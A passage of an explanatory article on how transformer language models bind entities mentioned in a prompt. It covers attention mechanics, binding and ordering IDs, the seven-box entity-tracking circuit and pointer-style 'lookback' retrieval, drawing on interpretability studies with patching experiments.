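# How language models retrieve an attribute of an entity through intermediate pointers

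## How a transformer looks up something stated earlier in its prompt

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Given the prompt "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", a capable model puts most of the probability on "Ann". *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) uses this prompt to introduce *binding*, the linking of things that belong together in a text, here Ann with pie and Pete with jam. In the 1980s, psychologists and philosophers argued over network models of the mind, and a central issue was whether neural networks could bind arbitrary items at all. Today's models clearly can, and researchers can read and change every number inside those with public weights.

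The fact about Ann appears only in the prompt, so the model cannot have learned it in training. The model also produces "Ann" as its first word, without writing out any intermediate steps, so the whole lookup that selects "Ann" rather than "Pete" takes place while the model computes that one word.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Almost all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the "decoder-only" kind discussed here. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Rare names are often split into several tokens ("Pietro Mennea" makes four), but the example can be simplified by counting each word and punctuation mark as one token, which gives twelve. "Pete" is at position 1, "Ann" at 5, the first "pie" at 7,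 the second "pie" at 11 and the question mark at 12.

Each token starts out as a long list of numbers, a vector called its embedding, which depends only on the token's identity. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Every layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block computes a new vector for each position and adds it to the one already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the *residual stream*. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single attention head (a unit described below) often works with only 64 or 128. This leaves room for different layers to write into different subspaces, or sets of directions within the same vector. What a layer writes stays there until another layer removes it. The vector at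 "pie" can therefore hold the word itself, some information about the surrounding clause and something copied from "Ann" at once.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For the model to output "Ann", the vector at position 12 must give "Ann" the highest score. That vector began as the embedding of a question mark, so the information that the answer is "Ann" must come from earlier positions. The feed-forward blocks cannot move it there, because they work on each position separately. Attention is the only part of the network that carries information from one position to another, as Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*.

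### Queries, keys and values

An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel. Take one head in one layer, and write $r_t$ for the residual stream at position $t$ as it enters that layer. The head has four learned matrices. Three of them produce, for each position, a query $q_t = W_Q r_t$, a key $k_t = W_K r_t$ and a value $v_t = W_V r_t$. To find how strongly position $t$ attends to an earlier position $s$, the head takes the dot product of the query at $t$ with the key at $s$, scales it by the size of the head, $d_h$, and normalises:

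$$\alpha_{t \to s} = \frac{\exp\left(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}{\sum_{u \le t} \exp\left(q_t \cdot k_u / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}$$

The weights over all available positions add up to 1. Because of the exponential, a modest lead in the scores becomes a large lead in the weights. If three positions have scaled scores of 4, 1 and 1, the first gets about 91 per cent of the attention and the other two about 4.5 per cent each. The head then mixes the values in these proportions, passes the mixture through its fourth matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at position $t$:

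$$\text{output}_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{t \to s}\, v_s$$

(Both formulas leave out a rescaling step before each block and the adjustments by which models mark token positions.)

$W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine where the head reads from, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues call the first pair the query-key circuit and the second the output-value circuit, and stress that the choice of source is completely separable from the choice of content. A head can therefore match on one property of a token and copy another. The two vectors being matched can also differ, because they pass through different matrices and only need a high dot product afterwards. Every account of how "Ann" reaches the last token relies on this freedom.

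The layered design alone means that a lookup of this kind takes more than one layer. In the first layer, the query at position 12 comes only from the question mark's embedding, so it cannot depend on the word "pie". Some head has to bring information about the question to the last position before a head in a later layer can use it to search the earlier text.

### Nothing travels from right to left

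Both sums run only over positions up to $t$, so a token can attend to itself and to earlier tokens but not to later ones. In practice the network adds minus infinity to the score of every later position, which makes its weight exactly zero. The model learns by predicting each token from the ones before it, and without this restriction it would have access to the token it is supposed to predict.

In the example, the vector at "Ann", position 5, never contains any information about "pie", which comes later in the prompt. Its embedding depends on "Ann" alone. The first layer can add information only from positions 1 to 5, which hold "Pete", "loves", "jam", a comma and "Ann". Every later layer draws on the same five positions, whose vectors also contain nothing from further right. Replacing "pie" with "tea" in the prompt would therefore leave every number at position 5 unchanged.

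So a search for "pie" from the question cannot single out "Ann", because the keys at "Ann" and "Pete" contain no information about what either of them loves. The search can find the first "pie", at position 7, and that position can hold information about Ann because Ann came earlier. The reverse question, "What does Ann love?", is easier in this respect because the answer comes after the name. The vector at "pie" can therefore hold a copy of "Ann", and a search for "Ann" can find the answer directly.

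Gur-Arieh and colleagues make the same argument with "Tim loves tea". They conclude that to answer "Who loves tea?", the model must first pick up a pointer in an earlier step, a piece of information that lets attention find the token "Tim" later on. The restriction alone supports a slightly weaker conclusion, that something about Ann has to reach a later token before the model can use it to answer the question. This could be the word "Ann", ready for output, or only a reference to the place where "Ann" stands, and experiments are needed to tell which.

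### The task in general form

Two people and two foods are too few to tell rival explanations apart, so researchers use a family of prompts built on the same plan. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' definition, there are $m$ roles, such as person and food, each with its own list of possible entities. An entity group combines one entity from each list in a single clause. A prompt contains $n$ groups with no entities in common, followed by a question that names the *query entity* and asks for the *target entity* from the same group. The target's position within its group matters a good deal because of the left-to-right restriction.

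| Groups in the prompt | Question | Query entity | Target entity | Target's place in its group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Pete, jam), (Ann, pie) | Who loves pie? | pie | Ann | first of two |
| (Pete, jam), (Ann, pie) | What does Ann love? | Ann | pie | second of two |
| (John, rock, piano), (Mary, pop, guitar) | What music did Mary play on the guitar? | Mary and guitar | pop | second of three |

When a group has three members, the question names two of them and asks for the third. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote ten tasks like this, one with groups of two and nine with groups of three, on topics such as concerts, laboratory work and deliveries. The researchers varied the number of groups from 3 to 20. With 20 groups, guessing at random among the entities in the right role would be correct one time in twenty.

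### Reading the inside of a network, and changing it

The simplest way to find out what a vector contains is a *linear probe*. The researcher collects vectors from many runs, labels each with some property of the input, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the vector. Gur-Arieh and colleagues trained probes to tell which group in the list an entity token belonged to. The probes separated the first and last groups well and the middle ones poorly. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, as Ferrando and colleagues caution. The probe may also have learned the task by itself, so careful studies train another on randomised labels for comparison. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) construct a small network in which a probe finds information that, by design, has no effect on the output.

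To learn what information a model uses, researchers have to change something inside it and see how the answer changes. In an *interchange intervention*, also known as activation patching, they run the model on two prompts, an original and a counterfactual. They then run the original again, but replace one internal state, such as the residual stream at one token after one layer, with the same state from the counterfactual run, and let the rest of the computation continue from there. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In the original story, David and Carla fill containers with drinks, and the model is asked what Bob believes the bottle contains. Bob does not appear in the story, so the model answers "unknown". In the counterfactual story, Bob replaces David and fills the bottle with beer. When the researchers copied the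 vectors for "Bob" from the counterfactual story into the original run, the answer changed to "beer". The copied vectors evidently held the information the model needed to connect the question with the story. Researchers can also swap only part of a vector, by replacing the original's component in a chosen subspace with the counterfactual's and leaving the other directions unchanged.

A changed answer is only informative if someone has predicted which answer it should change to. The predictions come from a *causal model*, a short algorithm with named variables that might describe what the network does. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it adds the first two, stores the sum somewhere, and adds the third. For the input (1, 2, 3) the stored sum is 3, and for (4, 5, 6) it is 9. If the 9 replaces the stored 3 in the run on (1,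 2, 3), the algorithm outputs 9 + 3 = 12. If the network also outputs 12 after the corresponding swap at the suspected location, that supports the hypothesis.

This match is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the swap would also give 12 (1 + 11) if the location held the sum of the last two numbers. The counterfactual (4, 6, 9) distinguishes the two hypotheses, since the first predicts 13 and the second predicts 16. Geiger and colleagues rule out such coincidences by requiring a match for every possible pair of inputs, which is feasible for single digits but not for English prose. Studies of language models test a sample of pairs instead, so it is important to choose pairs for which the rival explanations predict different answers. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops a general theory based on the same approach. It defines a causal model as a set of variables,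 each with a rule that fixes its value from the others, and an intervention as the replacement of a variable's rule with a constant.

The usual score for such tests is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of pairs for which the network's answer after the swap matches the causal model's answer after the corresponding swap. The causal model's answer after the swap has to differ from the network's original answer, because otherwise swaps that change nothing would get a perfect score. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) rests on the idea behind this measure, that having a certain causal structure means satisfying a set of statements about what would happen under interventions.

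Geva and colleagues introduced *attention knockout* to test routes between tokens. The researcher sets the attention score from one position to another to minus infinity, in all heads and usually over several neighbouring layers, so that no information can pass directly between the two in those layers. A large drop in performance means that important information took that route. In a task about objects in boxes ("Which box is the medicine in?"), Gur-Arieh and colleagues blocked the last token from attending to the query entity in layers 11 to 16, and accuracy fell from 98 to 37 per cent. When they also blocked attention to the token right after the query entity, accuracy fell to 8 per cent, although blocking attention to that token alone lowered accuracy by only one point. Part of the information had evidently passed through that token. A small drop after a knockout is therefore poor evidence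 that a route carries no information, since the same information may have taken another route.

Interchange interventions at the last token, where the answer has to appear, reveal a distinct stage before the answer is present there. In gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the last token's vector in layers 16 to 18 holds information that determines which entity the model will retrieve, but contains the entity itself only in later layers. Prakash and colleagues found a similar order in the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct, where swaps at the last token redirect the model's answer from layer 34 on, but the answer is present there only after layer 56. So for some layers, the last token's vector determines that the answer will be "Ann" without yet containing "Ann". Just before the model retrieves the answer, that vector might hold the place of Ann's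 clause in the order of mention, the queried word "pie", or a pointer that leads back to "Ann" itself.

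## Retrieval by order of mention

A language model can answer "Who loves pie?" by identifying that the clause about pie came second and then fetching the person from the second clause. Just before retrieval, the last token's vector holds that clause's place in the order of mention. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this the *positional mechanism*. It was the prevailing explanation until 2025, but their experiments showed that it is only one of several ways models retrieve the answer.

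The causal model for this account has a single intermediate variable, $P$. If $G_1, \dots, G_n$ are the groups in order of mention and $q$ is the query entity, then

$$P := \text{the } i \text{ for which } q \in G_i, \qquad \text{answer} := \text{the member of } G_P \text{ in the role asked for.}$$

Once $P$ has a value, the query entity plays no further part. This predicts the result of a patching experiment in which the original is the prompt about Pete and Ann, with $P = 2$, and the counterfactual is "Tim loves tea, Joe loves ale. Who loves tea?", with $P = 1$. If a researcher copies the state that holds $P$ from the counterfactual run into the original run, the model should answer "Pete", the person in the original's first clause. Copying the finished answer would give "Tim" instead, and a search for "tea" would find nothing in the original. The test is better with more than two groups,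 because with two, a model that the patch merely disrupted would also answer "Pete" about half the time.

"Positional" here means order among groups, not token position. Adding "As everybody knows," to the start of the prompt shifts every later token but leaves Ann's clause second, while adding "Tim loves tea," makes it third. The distinction matters because the study that began this line of work found that token position has almost no effect on which entities a model links together.

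### Binding IDs

In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) mainly used prompts that say, in separate sentences, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then ask for the city where one of them lives. Their main model was LLaMA-30b, an open model from Meta. They proposed that the model tags each pair of name and country with a *binding ID* that does not depend on the words in the pair. The vectors at "Alice" and "France" both carry the first ID, and those at "Bob" and "Thailand" carry the second. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country with the same ID as Bob.

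In the first experiment, the researchers replaced a word's vectors, in all layers, with vectors from a prompt about other people and countries. When they replaced the first country, the model answered questions about Alice with the new country and questions about Bob as before. When they replaced both the first name and the first country, the model answered correctly about the new name but gave roughly equal probabilities to all the answers when asked about Alice. The transplanted country had belonged to a different person in its own prompt, so its vectors could not have encoded that it goes with Alice. The link between Alice and the new country had to be something that the first country in one prompt shares with the first person in another.

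Feng and Steinhardt tested whether the model matches people with countries by token position. LLaMA and Pythia, the other model family in the study, encode position inside the attention blocks by rotating each query and key through an angle that depends on the token's position. A researcher can therefore change a token's apparent position without changing its residual stream. Feng and Steinhardt gradually shifted the apparent positions of the two names until they had swapped. If the model matched people with countries by token position, its answers should have switched, but they hardly changed. Moving the countries slightly favoured whichever country came later, regardless of the person in the question. The researchers treated this as a general bias and corrected for it in their accuracy scores.

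This result is compatible with retrieval by order of mention. The researchers moved vectors that had already formed, so any record of order inside them would have moved too. The experiment rules out a lookup based on a token's position, but the tag could still be a number in a sequence. Feng and Steinhardt equate each pair's tag with its number in the list. In their prompts, each person has one country and the pairs follow one another, so a person and a country belong to the same pair exactly when they have the same place in the order.

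Their next hypothesis was that the model attaches the tag by simple addition. If $f_A(a)$ is the vector for attribute $a$ (here a country) and $b_A(k)$ is the tag of the $k$-th pair, the state at the attribute is

$$\Gamma_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k),$$

and the state at the entity has the same form, with its own vectors $f_E$ and $b_E$. The tags themselves are not directly observable, but their differences are. Averaged over many prompts, the particular countries cancel out, and the average state at the second country minus the average state at the first gives $b_A(2) - b_A(1)$. The researchers estimated this difference from 500 samples, added it to the first country and subtracted it from the second, which should exchange the two tags and leave the countries alone. They did the same with the names.

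| Change to the states | Accuracy, asked about the first person | Accuracy, asked about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the names' tags | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |
| Add random vectors of the same length | 97–98% | 100% |

The accuracy score compares only the answers the prompt makes available, so a model that had lost the link between names and countries would score about 50 per cent. Scores near zero mean the model consistently gave the other person's city. The recovery after both exchanges is also hard to explain as damage, since making both changed twice as many states as making one.

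The edited links also supported further reasoning. In a harder task for LLaMA-65b, the prompt gave the country whose capital each person lived in, and the question included the colour that the resident of each city likes. Swapping the tags of either the names or the countries lowered accuracy on the favourite colour from 73–79 per cent to 24–28 per cent, and swapping both restored it to 71–77 per cent.

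Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large LLaMA and Pythia model they tested, and the interventions worked better in larger models. The tags also carried over between tasks. With three pairs, the researchers replaced the tag differences in the capitals prompts with differences measured on other prompts. Accuracy was 88 per cent with the task's own differences and 80 per cent with those from a task about favourite foods, against about 30 per cent with random vectors. Differences from sentences of the form "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively" gave 87 per cent. These sentences name all the people before any of the countries, so the link cannot depend on a person and a country appearing in the same clause, but their matching positions in the two lists would explain it.

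Tags can be a fractional number of units apart. In LLaMA-13b, many weighted sums of tag differences also worked as tags if the two pairs received tags that were different enough. Accuracy fell to about 50 per cent when the tags were close together. Feng and Steinhardt suggested that certain attention heads compare the tags, and *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) later looked for this comparison inside single heads.

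One multiple-choice task worked differently. The prompt listed two options, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", and then gave a film review for the model to classify by letter. LLaMA-30b could not do this with the options placed first, so Feng and Steinhardt used tulu-13b, a model with additional training on instructions. They swapped the letters in a second prompt and copied over only the vectors at the last token of each option word and the space after it. The model's answers switched almost completely, although they should not have changed if the model relied on binding IDs, since these tokens and the order of the options are the same in both prompts. The copied vectors evidently held each option together with its letter, a strategy that Feng and Steinhardt call *direct binding*. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) cites other researchers' hypothesis that models do use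 order in multiple-choice questions, first finding the answer's place in the list of options and then fetching the letter at that place.

Binding IDs also appear in simpler networks. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on sequences like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct next word is "tall". Exchanging average tag vectors switched the answer in up to 100 per cent of cases, both in a transformer and in a plain feed-forward network without attention. The share fell to 23 per cent with a vocabulary of five tokens, and to 44 per cent when every token appeared in training only as an entity or only as an attribute. Varied data seem to matter more than architecture in developing these tags. The sequences contained just two pairs, so they cannot show whether the tags are positions in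 an order or arbitrary labels.

### Ordering IDs

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, looked directly for information about order. They define an *ordering ID* as the position of an entity or attribute in the input order, whether or not the text relates it to anything else. Prakash and colleagues use the term the same way in their study of beliefs, but count each kind of thing separately. In a story that mentions Bob and then Carla, Bob has the first character ID and Carla has the second, and changing their names would not change the IDs.

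Dai and colleagues used prompts that place seven objects in seven lettered boxes, such as coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. Each prompt ends with a phrase such as "Box Z contains the". From 1,000 prompts, they collected the vectors at the box's letter in this final phrase and applied *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. In layer 8 of Llama2-7B, the first of these directions arranged the boxes by order of mention, even though the analysis was not given that order.

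To find out whether the model uses this direction, they moved the vector for the first box along it. If $x$ is the original vector and $B$ projects it onto the subspace that the analysis found, the edited vector is

$$x^{*} = x + \alpha B^{\top}(Bx + \beta v),$$

where $v$ is the length of a step, $\beta$ is the number of steps and $\alpha$ scales the whole edit. If the direction holds the ordering ID, one step should change the answer from the first object to the second, two steps should change it to the third, and so on. One prompt listed coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat, and asked about the box with the coffee. With one to six steps, Llama2-7B answered "stone", "map", "map", "string", "watch" and "meat". It repeated the map and skipped the coat. Dai and colleagues explain such slips by the way order is spread along the direction: each place in the list occupies a range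 of values, so a step of fixed length can stay inside one range or jump over another.

Across prompts, each object's score peaked when the number of steps roughly matched its place in the order of mention. The pattern also appeared in five sets of sentences with other verbs, such as "sell" and "push", and in Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and a version of Llama fine-tuned on arithmetic. The edits had the most effect in the middle layers, from about 7 to 15 in Llama2-7B.

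Because later boxes also have higher token positions, the researchers ran three checks to separate the two:

- They put filler such as "I will find out that" in front of the list. The value along the direction had almost no correlation with the length of the filler but a high correlation with the order of the boxes.
- They repeated a fixed clause, which adds tokens without adding a new box, so that boxes with different places in the order stood at the same token position. The direction still arranged them by order.
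- They inserted a string of interjections ("ah, ah, ...") after the first pair, so that the old token position of the second box now held an interjection. One step along the direction still led the model to the second object.

These results suggest a more specific reading of Feng and Steinhardt's tags, in which the model records how many entities of the same kind have come before, and shifting token positions does not change that record. Dai and colleagues also tested sentences that mention objects and boxes without putting anything in a box, and the order of the objects and boxes still correlated strongly along the direction. The direction therefore encodes order even when there is nothing to link. A model that links entities by order is using a property they have whether or not they are linked, and this works as long as the text introduces them in matching order.

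The study examined only the question, so it does not show how the model encodes order of mention in the vectors of the earlier text, or which attention heads use that order to find the object.

### The entity-tracking circuit

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced the heads involved in the same seven-box task in the first version of Llama-7B. Their method, path patching, replaces the signal that one head passes to another with the signal from a run on random boxes, objects and questions. The more this lowers the probability of the correct answer, the more the connection matters. They worked backwards from the heads that directly affect the output and found 90 heads, then removed those that contributed little. The remaining 72 fall into four groups.

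| Group | Heads | Where they operate | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure Readers | 5 | earlier mention of the queried box | attend mostly to their own clause; exact function unknown |
| Position Detectors | 20 | the box's letter in the question | find the place of the correct object |
| Position Transmitters | 7 | last token | bring this place to the last token |
| Value Fetchers | 40 | last token | attend to the correct object and copy it |

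The Position Transmitters affect the queries of the Value Fetchers, and so influence where those heads attend. The Value Fetchers then retrieve the object from the token where the prompt first names it. In these prompts the object comes before its box ("The apple is in Box F"), so the vector at "apple" contains no information about the letter F, but it can record that the apple was the first object.

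The researchers identified these roles with three kinds of counterfactual. In one example, the original prompt puts a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and asks about Box X. The counterfactual puts a book, a cup and a computer in Boxes A, B and C, and asks about Box C. If a group of heads carries the place of the correct object, copying the group's output from the counterfactual run into the original run should change the answer to "cross", the third object in the original. The other two kinds tested whether heads carry the object itself or the letter of the box. For each group, the researchers trained a procedure to select the heads that produced the predicted change. All 40 Value Fetchers carried the object, while 14 of the 20 Position Detectors and 5 of the 7 Position Transmitters carried its place.

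To test the whole circuit of 72 attention heads, Prakash and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average output. Accuracy stayed at 66 per cent, the same as in the full model, compared with 14 per cent expected from guessing and about zero for random sets of 72 heads. The same circuit also recovered between 88 and 97 per cent of the accuracy of three models fine-tuned from Llama-7B. Two of these, trained on arithmetic, reached 82 per cent on the box task. When the researchers copied the Value Fetchers' output from these two models into Llama-7B, its accuracy rose to the same level, so fine-tuning had apparently improved the existing mechanism without replacing it.

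The perfect match in accuracy shows that these heads are sufficient for the task, but the evidence that order of mention is what passes between them is weaker. The researchers copied the output of the Position Transmitters from altered prompts and counted how often the model named the object at the corresponding place. It did so at most 38 per cent of the time. With random text at the start, the figure was 35 per cent, which is consistent with an order that ignores token position. With an extra box at the start, it was 25 per cent when the researchers scored the answers as if that box did not count, which suggests that the model did count it.

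Two other results are harder to explain if the model only counts. Changing the relevant clause to say that an object is *not* in a box lowered the figure to 18 per cent, and putting the box before the object lowered it to 16 per cent, although neither change affects the order of the clauses. Prakash and colleagues suggested that the model probably counts the associations between boxes and objects but also tracks the type of each association, though they called this speculation that needed more work.

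The circuit was also incomplete. Removing the Value Fetchers reduced the circuit's accuracy to zero, but the full model without them still scored 19 per cent, so other heads must be able to do some of the same work.

### Few groups, and mostly one kind of question

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) presents binding IDs, ordering IDs and the seven-box circuit as a single line of work, but the evidence in the three studies is uneven. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that the strong results, in both Feng and Steinhardt's study and the later one on beliefs, came from prompts with only two or three groups. The two studies with seven groups also found that models used order of mention, but it predicted the models' answers much less reliably.

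The strong results also came mostly from questions about the last entity in a group, such as the country in "Alice lives in the capital city of France". In one of their side experiments, Feng and Steinhardt used groups of a name, a country and a hobby, and also asked for the name, which came first. Exchanging the tags lowered accuracy from 100 per cent to between 0 and 3 per cent, but those prompts again had only two groups. In the seven-box studies, the question always asked for the object, the first entity in its group.

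The choice of question matters because the vector at a final entity such as "France" may hold a copy of "Alice" as well as a tag. Exchanging average tags would leave such a copy in place, yet the answers still switched almost every time, so with two pairs the tag had more effect on the answer than any copy of the name. This may not hold for longer lists. A list of two pairs has only a first and a last, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues later found that retrieval by order works well at both ends of a long list but poorly in the middle.

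## Two lookups in a row: pointer, address and payload

Once a model has identified the second clause as the right one, it still has to retrieve the word from it. In the seven-box circuit, one group of heads brought the place of the correct object to the last token, and another group used that place to fetch the object. In their later study of beliefs, Prakash and colleagues found a similar fetching step in the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They also found that an earlier lookup, which supplies the place, works the same way. They call the shared pattern a *lookback*.

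The stories all follow the same plan. Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob takes an opaque bottle and fills it with beer, and then Carla takes an opaque cup and fills it with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains, and the correct answer is "coffee".

### Address, payload and pointer

A lookback starts from source information that can serve as a reference, such as the fact that Carla is the second character. Attention copies this reference to two other tokens. One copy, the *address*, goes to a token whose vector also holds the information to be retrieved, the *payload*. In the story, this token is "coffee". The other copy, the *pointer*, goes to a later token, such as the last one in the prompt.

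A head at the last token then forms its query from the pointer, while the address supplies the key at "coffee". The pointer and address are copies of the same reference, so the query and key have a high dot product and the head attends to "coffee". Its value and output matrices copy the payload to the last token. Following a pointer this way is called *dereferencing*, a term from programming, where a pointer is a variable that stores the location of other data.

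Prakash and colleagues suggest why training might produce this arrangement. The model processes the story before the question, so at "coffee" it has no information about which fact will be needed. It can still store each fact beside an address, then fetch the right one when the question supplies a pointer.

A toy version with four numbers per token shows how the matching works. The first two numbers identify a character, with (1, 0) for the first and (0, 1) for the second. The last two identify a drink in the same code. Just before the lookup, the vectors are

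$$r_{\text{beer}} = (1, 0, 1, 0), \qquad r_{\text{coffee}} = (0, 1, 0, 1), \qquad r_{\text{last}} = (0, 1, 0, 0).$$

The last token holds a pointer to the second character and nothing about drinks. Suppose that the head's query and key matrices read only the first two numbers, and that a full match gives a scaled score of 4 and a mismatch gives 0. "Coffee" then scores 4 and "beer" scores 0. Leaving out all other tokens, the attention weights are

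$$\alpha_{\text{coffee}} = \frac{e^4}{e^4 + e^0} \approx 0.982, \qquad \alpha_{\text{beer}} = \frac{e^0}{e^4 + e^0} \approx 0.018.$$

If the value and output matrices copy only the last two numbers of each vector, the head adds 0.982 × (0, 1) + 0.018 × (1, 0) = (0.018, 0.982) to the last two numbers of the last token's vector. That vector becomes (0, 1, 0.018, 0.982), which also identifies the second drink.

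Changing the pointer to (1, 0) would fetch the first drink's reference instead, and so would swapping the two addresses while leaving the payloads in place. If the pointer and both addresses changed together, they would still match and the result would be the same. Prakash and colleagues used this property to test whether pointer and address come from one source.

### How this differs from an induction head

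Induction heads also depend on two attention steps in different layers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines them by two behaviours, prefix matching and copying. Suppose a text has mentioned "Ann Lee" and now reaches "Ann" again. A "previous token" head in an early layer has copied "Ann" into the vector at "Lee". A later head at the second "Ann" attends to "Lee", because "Ann" preceded it, and raises the probability of "Lee" as the next word. Researchers call this K-composition because the earlier head's output enters the later head's key.

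The copy of "Ann" at "Lee" resembles an address, and "Lee" resembles a payload. But the search starts from the word "Ann", which is already in the text at that point. In a lookback, the model also has to copy the reference over to the token where the search starts. Prakash and colleagues regard this second copy as a fundamental difference.

A less common kind of induction head comes closer. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes how a "duplicate token" head at the second "Ann" finds the first "Ann" and fetches its position. Through Q-composition, a later head builds its query from that position and attends to the token after it. The fetched position is something like a pointer, but the key is just a token's own position, which no head had to copy there.

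| Pattern | What forms the query | What forms the key |
|---|---|---|
| Induction head with K-composition | the current word, already in place | the preceding word, which an earlier head copied there |
| Induction head with Q-composition | the position of an earlier occurrence, which an earlier head fetched | the token's own position, already in place |
| Lookback | a reference that earlier heads brought from elsewhere | the same reference, which earlier heads also copied there |

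A lookback therefore combines both kinds of composition. This makes it more flexible than simple repetition, because the reference does not have to be the word at either token that attention connects.

### From Carla's cup to the word "coffee"

According to Prakash and colleagues, the model first gives every character, container and drink an ordering ID. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each first in their category, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are second. Two lookbacks then use these IDs.

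The *binding lookback* finds the right event. While processing the story, the model copies Carla's ID and the cup's ID to "coffee", where they form an address. The payload stored with them is the coffee's ordering ID, "second drink". In the question, the words "Carla" and "cup" receive the same two IDs, and attention copies these to the last token as a pointer. The pointer matches the address at "coffee", so the last token receives the payload, "second drink".

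The *answer lookback* turns this ID into a word. The ID "second drink" at the last token is the pointer, and the same ID at "coffee" is now the address. The payload is the word "coffee", which the model outputs. So the payload of the binding lookback is the pointer of the answer lookback. Prakash and colleagues compare this to a double pointer in C, which leads to another pointer rather than directly to the data.

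As a causal model, the chain has two steps. Let $c_i$, $o_i$ and $s_i$ be the character, container and drink in event $i$, let $q_c$ and $q_o$ be the character and container in the question, and write $\mathrm{id}(x)$ for the ordering ID of $x$. Then

$$D := \mathrm{id}(s_i) \ \text{ for the } i \text{ with } \big(\mathrm{id}(c_i), \mathrm{id}(o_i)\big) = \big(\mathrm{id}(q_c), \mathrm{id}(q_o)\big),$$

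$$\text{answer} := s_j \ \text{ for the } j \text{ with } \mathrm{id}(s_j) = D.$$

If the question is what Carla believes the *bottle* contains, the pointer combines the second character with the first container and matches neither event. Carla did not fill the bottle, so the correct answer under the prompt's instructions is "unknown".

In the second step of the toy example, the last token holds (0.018, 0.982) in the part for drinks. A later head compares this with the same part of the earlier tokens. With the same scaling as before, "coffee" scores about 3.93 and "beer" about 0.07, so "coffee" receives 97.9 per cent of the attention. The slight imprecision of the first lookup hardly affects the second, because the softmax sharpens the difference again.

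Both lookbacks attend to the same token in this story, so the model could have retrieved the word "coffee" on the first one. A correct answer alone doesn't rule this out. The evidence for the intermediate step comes from patching.

### Locating each part in Llama-3-70B-Instruct

Prakash and colleagues built a dataset of such stories, CausalToM, because existing tests of belief tracking were hard to edit one element at a time. In one story from an earlier benchmark, BigToM, someone opens a gate during a flood and releases the water, and the rest of the story makes no sense if the gate stays closed. CausalToM uses templates in which each character, container or drink can change separately. The researchers filled them from lists of 103 characters, 21 objects and 23 states (the drinks).

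Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered 95.7 per cent of the questions correctly when the story did not mention whether the characters could see each other. The researchers excluded the stories it got wrong and used 80 pairs of original and counterfactual stories in each experiment. They patched one range of tokens at a time and recorded the layers in which the answer changed as the causal model predicted.

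| Information changed | Tokens patched | Predicted answer in the example | Layers with agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source IDs of characters and containers | names and containers in the story, with the drinks' vectors held fixed | beer | 20–34 |
| Address and payload of the binding lookback | the two drinks | beer | 33–38 |
| Pointer of the answer lookback | last token | beer | 34–52 |
| Payload of the answer lookback | last token | tea | after 56 |

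To locate the source IDs, the researchers used a counterfactual in which Carla and her cup come first and both drinks are new. They copied the vectors of the characters and containers into the original run, but left the vectors at "beer" and "coffee" unchanged. Carla and the cup now carried the first IDs, so the question produced a pointer to the first event. The addresses had not changed, so this pointer matched the one at "beer", and the model answered "beer".

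When the researchers repeated the swap without holding the drinks fixed, the answer mostly stayed "coffee". The new IDs reached both the addresses and the pointer, so the two still matched. This contrast is good evidence that the two copies have a common source. If the swap had only disturbed the model's record of who did what, letting the disturbance spread further should not have restored the correct answer.

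The researchers also changed the two halves of the pointer separately. In a story where Carla fills a cup with tea and Bob fills a bottle with water, the correct answer to a question about what Carla believes the bottle contains is "unknown". When they exchanged only the characters' IDs, the pointer referred to Bob and the bottle, and the answer became "water". In another experiment, they exchanged the IDs of both the characters and the containers in the story but held the queried character's ID fixed, so that only the container's half of the pointer changed. The pointer then referred to Carla and the cup, and the answer became "tea". The language model therefore seems to combine a reference to a person with a reference to a thing, as the causal model requires.

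To test the address and payload of the binding lookback, the researchers used a counterfactual story with the same two events and drinks, but with the events in the opposite order. They replaced the vector at "beer" in the original with the vector at "beer" in the counterfactual, and did the same for "coffee". Each drink kept its word but received the IDs of the other position. The question's pointer still referred to the second event, so it now led to "beer".

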